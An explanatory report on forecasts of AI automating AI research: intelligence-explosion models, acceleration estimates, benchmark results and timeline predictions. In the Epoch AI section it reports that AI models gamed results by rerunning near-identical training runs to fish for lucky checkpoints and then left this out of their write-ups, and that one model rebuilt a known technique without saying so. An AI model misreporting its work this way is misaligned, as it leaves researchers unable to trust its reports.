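Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, begin their scenario later, when AI can do all the research at an AI company. They suppose that the company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. They also assume that, from then on, the company's stock of chips stays fixed, only its software improves, and nobody pauses the work to understand the new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks.

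One estimate is that AI software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. The estimate starts from the eight or nine months that training efficiency takes to double, then shortens this to six months to include improvements made after training. The further cut to three months is largely a judgement, made because more capable researchers are worth more than extra copies of existing ones.

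Nine hundred times the labour produces far less than 900 times the progress, because the researchers share the same chips and partly duplicate one another's work. Under the Cobb-Douglas rule, with equal weights on labour and compute, thinking 30 times as fast speeds up software progress by √30, or about 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 2.8, for a total of about 15. Five AI researchers surveyed about the same scenario gave guesses that imply a factor of 10 when they estimated the total directly and 28 when they estimated its sources one by one. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Their estimate is deliberately cautious, partly because weaker AI systems will already have used up some of the easy gains. At the median, software would double every 11 days.

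Whether those 11 days then shrink or grow depends on the returns to research, r. Davidson and Houlden start from the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and raise it to about 4, for much the same reasons as Eth and Davidson. They then lower it to about 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever larger computers on which to discover new methods. Finally, they allow for the ideas that people and AI will have used up by 2030, which gives a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each adjustment is larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1, so the model only weakly supports the view that progress would accelerate at all. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of acceleration at about 60%.

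At the median values, the growth exponent starts at 1.05, and each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. The next table shows how long ten doublings would take after full automation if r stayed constant. At the recent pace, they would take 30 months.

| Returns to research | Starts 2 times as fast | Starts 8 times as fast | Starts 32 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.4 | 89 months | 22 months | 5.5 months |
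| r = 1.2 | 13 months | 3.2 months | 25 days |
| r = 3.6 | 8.4 months | 2.1 months | 16 days |

Lowering returns changes the timeline more than raising them by the same factor. Raising r from 1.2 to 3.6 cuts the time for the ten doublings by about a third, but lowering it from 1.2 to 0.4 makes them take seven times as long.

### How far software can go

In the full model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero when software can't get any better, so Davidson and Houlden also have to estimate how far away that limit is.

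They assume that training the first AI system able to do all AI research will take about 10²⁸ operations, ten thousand times as many as they estimate a human brain performs while learning. Allowing for errors in both numbers, they put the ratio between 100 and a million. They then ask how far a learning system could improve on the brain. A brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in perhaps a billion data points in thirty years, at one a second. The usual rule for language models calls for about 20 fragments of text per parameter, so a network of that size would need far more data. If brains follow the same rule, a smaller network with more data might match the brain's performance with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Better teaching material and learning algorithms could bring further gains.

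Altogether, they estimate that training efficiency could improve by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. The largest recorded gain they cite is about a hundredfold in three years, for GPT-2. They concede that their estimate involves a lot of guesswork.

The limit starts to affect progress long before software reaches it. At the median values, r falls below 1 after roughly a 70-fold gain in training efficiency, and the pace never rises more than about a third above its starting level. In a typical run of the model, progress therefore speeds up suddenly, accelerates only briefly, and then gradually slows over a long period.

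### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. The table shows how often the model produced several years of AI progress, measured at the recent pace, in a much shorter time.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

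These are years of overall progress, half of which has recently come from more compute. Since the model includes no new chips, three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress. For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, and about three more to get to OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

Feedback has little net effect on the one-year figures. To fit six years of software progress into one, software has to improve at an average of six times the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden draw the starting speed-up evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 32, so it is above 6 in 60% of cases and above 20, which is enough for ten years' worth, in 17%. These percentages leave out the feedback loop, yet they almost match the full model's 57% and 18%. In the full model, some fast starts slow down and some slower ones accelerate,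 and over a year the two effects roughly cancel out.

The four-month figures do depend on feedback. To make ten years' worth of progress in four months, software would have to improve at 60 times its recent pace. That is nearly twice the largest starting speed-up in the model, so all of that 12% depends on progress accelerating after the start.

Davidson and Houlden tested two changes to the model. The first requires the company to train each new generation from scratch, so each time the pace of progress doubles, the company uses one doubling of software efficiency to halve the length of its training runs. This hardly changes the results. It weakens the acceleration, but also the slowdown in simulations with low returns, because a company whose progress is slowing can allow more time for training. The second change has AI's contribution build up over five years instead of arriving all at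 once. The chance of ten years' worth of progress in one year then rises to 32%, though this version also uses more optimistic values for r and for the distance to the limit.

They call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. Their main conclusion is that progress over a year could easily average more than three times its past rate and might average more than ten times that rate, but won't average 30 times without a new paradigm.

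The most disputed assumption is that extra labour can always make up for a lack of chips. If the two have equal weights and the elasticity of substitution between them is about 0.7 instead of 1, software progress can reach at most 5.7 times its old pace, just short of the sixfold pace needed to fit three years' worth of progress into one. The model's most likely outcome would then be impossible, unless better software also reduced the compute that experiments need.

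### Six years to a singularity

Holding chips fixed is a cautious assumption, since an AI company would presumably buy as many as it could during such an explosion. Better AI could also help design better chips and run the factories that make them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* roughly estimates a chance of about 50% that the software feedback loop could keep progress accelerating by itself, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops with higher odds also take longer to get going.

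The 2026 growth model by Davidson and colleagues reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated but automation elsewhere is only 5%. This happens because the feedback loops are linked. Even 5% automation connects software to chips and to the economic output that pays for more research.

Growth that reaches a singularity in six years need not look dramatic for most of that time. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes a sixth less time than the one before, which corresponds to p = 1.26. Infinitely many doublings then take six years in total. Slightly fewer than ten of them happen in the first five years, for a gain of about 900-fold, and all the rest happen in the sixth. This curve is a simplification, not the path in the simulation, but any smooth approach to a singularity has most of its doublings near the end.

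Ord's condition for a singularity is that generation times approach zero. That is especially hard to meet here because the model includes chips, which have one of the longest generation times in the loop. Even so, an economy that followed the equations for five years would be unrecognizable.

### One year to superintelligence

*Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes in full a passage in which Cotra starts from the present instead of from full automation. She reasons that about a year's worth of AI progress took AI from modestly affecting the pace of research to roughly doubling it. At the new pace, the next year's worth of progress should take six months and double the pace again. The next two doublings should take three months and then six weeks.

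| Months from now | Pace, compared with before AI helped | Progress gained, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 0 |
| 6 | 4 times | 1 |
| 9 | 8 times | 2 |
| 10.5 | 16 times | 3 |
| 11.25 | 32 times | 4 |
| 12 | infinite | infinite |

Cotra calls this extrapolation naive. She expects software to reach a limit before its capabilities become infinite, but thinks the limit is very far away. She concludes that a smooth continuation would produce extreme superintelligence within a year. The series is slightly conservative in that the pace jumps only at the end of each step. If it rose smoothly during each step, the whole sequence would take less than nine months.

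However, the conclusion depends heavily on the last few weeks. After ten and a half months, the total is three years' worth of progress, which Davidson and Houlden also consider more likely than not in the first year after full automation. If the pace were then capped at 16 times the old one, the first year would bring five years' worth of progress, or six if the cap were 32 times. At 32 times the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes 11 days, while a single pretraining run today takes months, so a limit on the pace seems likely to take effect before the limit on software efficiency.

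The rate of acceleration in Cotra's forecast is not especially extreme. In Davidson and Houlden's model, a year's worth of progress is eight doublings of software, and the pace doubles over those eight doublings if r is about 1.7, which is above their median of 1.2 but well inside their range. Cotra's forecast is much faster than theirs mainly because she applies that acceleration immediately, when AI still can't do all the research, and expects it to continue for longer.

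She also has only one doubling of the pace to extrapolate from, and small changes in how it is measured greatly affect the result. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that capability scores rose by about two years' worth of progress over the period in which the acceleration appeared. If each doubling requires two years' worth of progress, the next three take 12, 6 and 3 months, and the pace becomes infinite after two years instead of one. If each doubling requires twice as much progress as the last, because the remaining human work is harder to automate or the ideas are running out, every doubling takes six months and the pace never becomes infinite. Even then, after a year the pace would be eight times the old one, and AI would have made three years' worth of progress.

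### How much of the doubling can repeat

The extrapolation also assumes that AI caused most of the first doubling and can cause the next one in the same way. METR reports that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute when its researchers suddenly have more ideas to test. METR found that training compute did not speed up, but research compute could still have done so, because experiments use a separate share of a company's chips. Under Greenblatt's equation, which Tadepalli uses, a doubling requires a 5.3-fold uplift, but only a 2.5-fold uplift if research compute grows by the same factor. He calculates that accounting for growth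 in research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

His argument rests on what Anthropic had reason to do, and outsiders can't check what it did. If he is right, Cotra's series becomes hard to sustain early on. A company can give its agents more work overnight and move chips from other uses to research once or twice, but it can't keep doubling its research compute after six months, then three months, then six weeks.

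Davidson reaches a more mixed verdict after examining each link in the loop. METR's results strengthened his belief that more capable AI adds a great deal of research labour and led him to expect full automation sooner. They had much less effect on his view of whether that labour can keep producing progress without more chips. The pace of progress could double and still hit a bottleneck at several times today's pace. Davidson also notes that METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, though METR was not confident about this. He thinks the evidence favours acceleration but that it "could still go either way".

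His opinion carries some weight because he co-wrote both of the models above and has reason to find them convincing. His involvement in both also means that the models are not independent of each other. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, adds another of his calculations to the project's own forecasts. This toy model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software alone can sustain an explosion, which is the point in dispute.

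Lifland and colleagues also provide a useful check on such models. They now take METR's estimate to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this at less than 4%. Either something unlikely happened, METR's estimate is too high, or the model was wrong about how quickly AI's help grows. They looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

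People who know these models well still give very different odds. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, in a statement that Häggström reproduces. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation that Patel (2026) published, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put it above 50%. Davidson and Houlden's model starts from an estimate of r for computer vision by Erdil and two other researchers.

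## When would human engineers be outpaced?

People who predict that AI will overtake human engineers may have any of three events in mind, and these could happen years apart:

- AI beats experts at a set research task, where someone else has chosen the problem and decided how to score the answer.
- AI working alone advances a field faster than people working alone.
- People add almost nothing to a joint effort, so a lab would progress about as fast if they stopped contributing.

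Pocket calculators have been better than people at long division for decades, but they have never advanced mathematics by themselves. A lab whose AI systems could outpace its staff might still want to keep them, because the two together might do far more than either alone.

### A worked crossing point

Suppose that people working alone advance a field at 100 units a year, and that this pace rises by 10 every year. A self-improving system working alone starts at 5 units a year, and its pace doubles every year. After t years, the people's pace is 100 + 10t and the system's is 5 × 2^t. After four years, the system's pace is still lower, at 80 against 140. The two are equal after about 4.9 years, and after five the system's is higher, at 160 against 150.

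The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | System passes people after |
|---|---|
| As above | 4.9 years |
| The system starts at 2.5 | 6 years |
| People's pace rises by 20 a year | 5.4 years |
| People's pace doubles every three years | 6.5 years |
| Each of the system's doublings takes 20% longer than the last | 7.8 years |
| Each takes 41% longer (p = 0.5) | 14.5 years |
| The system's pace rises by 5 a year (p = 0) | never |

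A head start gives people little extra time against a system that doubles every year. Their initial 20-fold lead is only 4.3 doublings, so the system reaches their starting pace in 4.3 years and needs another seven months to make up for their progress since then. Doubling the lead would delay the system by just over a year. Even if the system started a thousand times lower, at 0.005, it would pass people after 15.6 years.

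The result depends much more on whether the doubling time stays constant. If each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, the delay is nearly three years, and a system whose pace grows linearly may never catch up.

The crossing is also hard to foresee. After two years the system works at a sixth of the engineers' pace, and after six years at twice their pace. Anyone who compares total output since the start will notice even later, because the system's total overtakes the engineers' only after about seven years.

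Human-directed engineering can also improve exponentially. Tadepalli estimates that staff at the leading AI labs has been doubling every nine and a half months. A self-modifying system that doubled every year would fall further behind while that growth lasted, although no company can keep hiring at that rate for long.

Human engineers also become more productive by using the AI system that is catching up with them. If it makes them four times as productive throughout, the system takes 7.1 years to pass them instead of 4.9. If their productivity gain grows as fast as the system improves, it never passes them, even though it eventually does nearly all the work. Testing whether AI alone outpaces people alone therefore requires a comparison with people who don't use AI, but almost no one at the leading labs still works without it.

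People stop mattering to the joint effort later still. If the two paces add up, people supply half of the total at the crossing point, 4% after ten years and less than 1% after about twelve. But if some of the work needs people, their share of the total doesn't show how much the effort depends on them. A lab that needs people for a tenth of its research would stop if they left, however fast its AI systems did the rest.

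### AI beats experts when there is a score to improve

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them, a skill they call experimental taste. The model under test only describes each experiment. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, carries out the experiment and reports the result. In each run, the model tries to get the best score it can using up to 40 hours on one H100, a standard AI chip. The eight tasks include choosing training text and fine-tuning a model.

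Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and budget but designed experiments without AI help. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If an expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' runs cost $9,123. The multiplier of the best models had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before then.

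At that rate, more efficient experts would not stay ahead for long. If the world's best researchers were four times as efficient as the experts in the test, Opus 5.5 would be less than one doubling behind them, or about ten weeks.

However, Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear acceleration in the quality of final results. Quality relative to the experts' scores has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, ignoring how much compute each run used. This may be because progress slows down within a run. If an expert's last ten hours add very little to the score, a model that is only slightly better can reach the same score many hours earlier. Steady gains in quality could then look like a sudden rise in efficiency as models approach the experts' level.

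The models also won without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 final submissions by originality. Some followed a known recipe, some combined several known methods, and a few modified one, but none contained a new component. None of the human submissions did either, and 72% of them combined known methods. So the test shows that AI can be better than experts at this kind of work, but not that it can replace the people who come up with new methods.

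Even on these tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 had some weaknesses. It rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a good result was luck. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, so models had to judge their own progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had been able to see their scores. But researchers at the leading labs often have to work without a reliable score.

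### AI struggles to invent a method on demand

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that requires more than combining known methods. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. For comparison, it used a technique recently published by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper on that technique or had internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, 75 times the budget for a TasteVal run.

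GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading. Its method also made training much slower, and accounting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from existing methods. Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but barely mentioned the reruns in its final write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left its reruns out. People therefore had to check every result, which uses up some of the time AI saves.

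Having the idea was only part of the difficulty. The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included descriptions of the human technique, but both models still failed to match it. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the technique, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried it but dropped it after several bad results.

This is a hard standard, because the human technique was already a known success. Human researchers also try many ideas that fail, and rarely publish them. Owen and Bye report no attempt by a human team to invent something comparable from the same starting point with the same budget. In this test, the models could not match one good recent invention, but we don't know how often a typical research team could.

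### Research without a fixed target

In TasteVal and Epoch AI's test, the models had specific numbers to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents a research question and left them to decide what would count as an answer. The questions came from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data a model receives has changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra money for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

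The reviewers gave scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done nearly all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But they dropped these ideas after small, weak tests and presented the negative results as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours.

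The agents also made poor use of good advice. A separate AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never recommended accepting a draft. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed a different approach. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared.

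Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions, so they may have preferred their own approach. In AI as Normal Technology's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about recursive self-improvement. But the result didn't entirely match what the team had expected. Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators gave a median chance of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Most of them also expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, which turned out to be too pessimistic.

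### Why the tests point in different directions

Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the other two tests, but that can't be the only reason it did well in TasteVal. TasteVal also included Opus 4.8, the model behind the two rejected papers, and its multiplier of 0.84 was statistically indistinguishable from the experts' level. Opus 4.8 was roughly as good as an expert when it had a score to improve, but produced poor research when it didn't.

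A visible score defines what counts as progress, shows quickly when an idea has failed, and makes it harder to mistake a weak result for a finished one. Without a score, researchers have to make these judgments themselves, and the agents in the open-ended study failed at them.

The tests also used different human comparisons. TasteVal's experts had the same 40 hours of chip time as the models. The other two tests compared a few days of AI work with projects that people had chosen themselves, worked on for much longer and judged good enough to write up. A person given six days and an unfamiliar question might have received a rejection too.

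Other tests suggest that choosing a question is harder for AI than designing a study. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report that the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Anthropic tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing.

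How much this weakness matters depends on how much of AI progress requires such judgement, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. AI as Normal Technology argues that improving well-defined scores can make AI systems more efficient but won't produce explosive progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, which suggests that AI can speed up a field a good deal before it can choose good questions by itself.

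Growth still depends on how much of the work people do. Jaffe and Sherburn combined their results with Cunningham and colleagues' model, assuming that AI directs all experiments and that no research money goes to people. The loop then keeps accelerating on its own for most of the values Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of the money still goes to people, this happens only for the upper half of those values, and for none of them once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. By this calculation, beating experts at set tasks is not enough for an explosion if a lab still needs many of its researchers.

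Epoch AI has begun to measure how much human work is left. It divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Repeating the ratings would show which tasks remain least automated, though the ratings are judgements.

### What the forecasts predict

The most detailed recent forecast is about AI outpacing people. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project predict when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. In November 2026, all of them expected it to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They used several methods:

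| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending growth in the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending the rise in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

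The dates are close together but not independent, because most of the methods rely on evidence about Anthropic. The February date assumes that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast by November, and is too early if the true speed-up was much smaller. It would also be later if the model had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in that run than in most of the others.

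The project's forecasts have changed quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company reaches that milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, so AI would outpace people at coding but not necessarily at research as a whole. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little further change in August. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, then gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, largely because of METR's report, the whole group expected one in 2027.

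TasteVal would have brought the August forecast forward too. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the project's model and kept Kokotajlo's other assumptions, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The new date assumes that AI gets better at choosing problems as fast as it gets better at choosing experiments, which TasteVal didn't measure.

The project's earlier record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But by their reading of METR's report, AI's speedup of research in November 2026 was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario may have overestimated how fast models would improve and underestimated how much such models would help researchers.

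The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This milestone is the closest to the point where people add almost nothing, because such an AI would be better than top experts at virtually every task. People could still add a little while chips are scarce, since any task they do frees chips for other work.

OpenAI's target is less demanding. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goals of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A system could meet the 2028 goal by carrying out whole research projects alone, even if it were slower than OpenAI's human staff. It would still have to do better than the agents in the open-ended study.

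In 2025 Anthropic predicted that a more capable system, which it called "powerful AI", would arrive sooner, by late 2026 or early 2027. This system would be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, so it would probably outpace human researchers in AI and many other fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the prediction precise enough to test and judged it unlikely to come true. Early 2027 is now only weeks away, and the failures in the tests above support that judgement.

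Researchers outside these groups have given a wide range of answers. Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Most expected AI to go from assisting researchers to developing AI autonomously, but they disagreed about when. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth.

The forecasts in a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers already look slow. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that the researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They expected AI to be able to download and fine-tune an open language model by itself as soon as 2028. Fine-tuning is a well-defined task, and by 2026 a benchmark called PostTrainBench was scoring agents on a very similar one.

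Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that professional forecasters, AI experts and the public all expected slower progress than occurred over the 18 months to October 2026. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. If OpenAI's target slipped by the same proportion, its automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and early 2033, though a pattern found in short-term predictions may not hold for a prediction made more than two years ahead.
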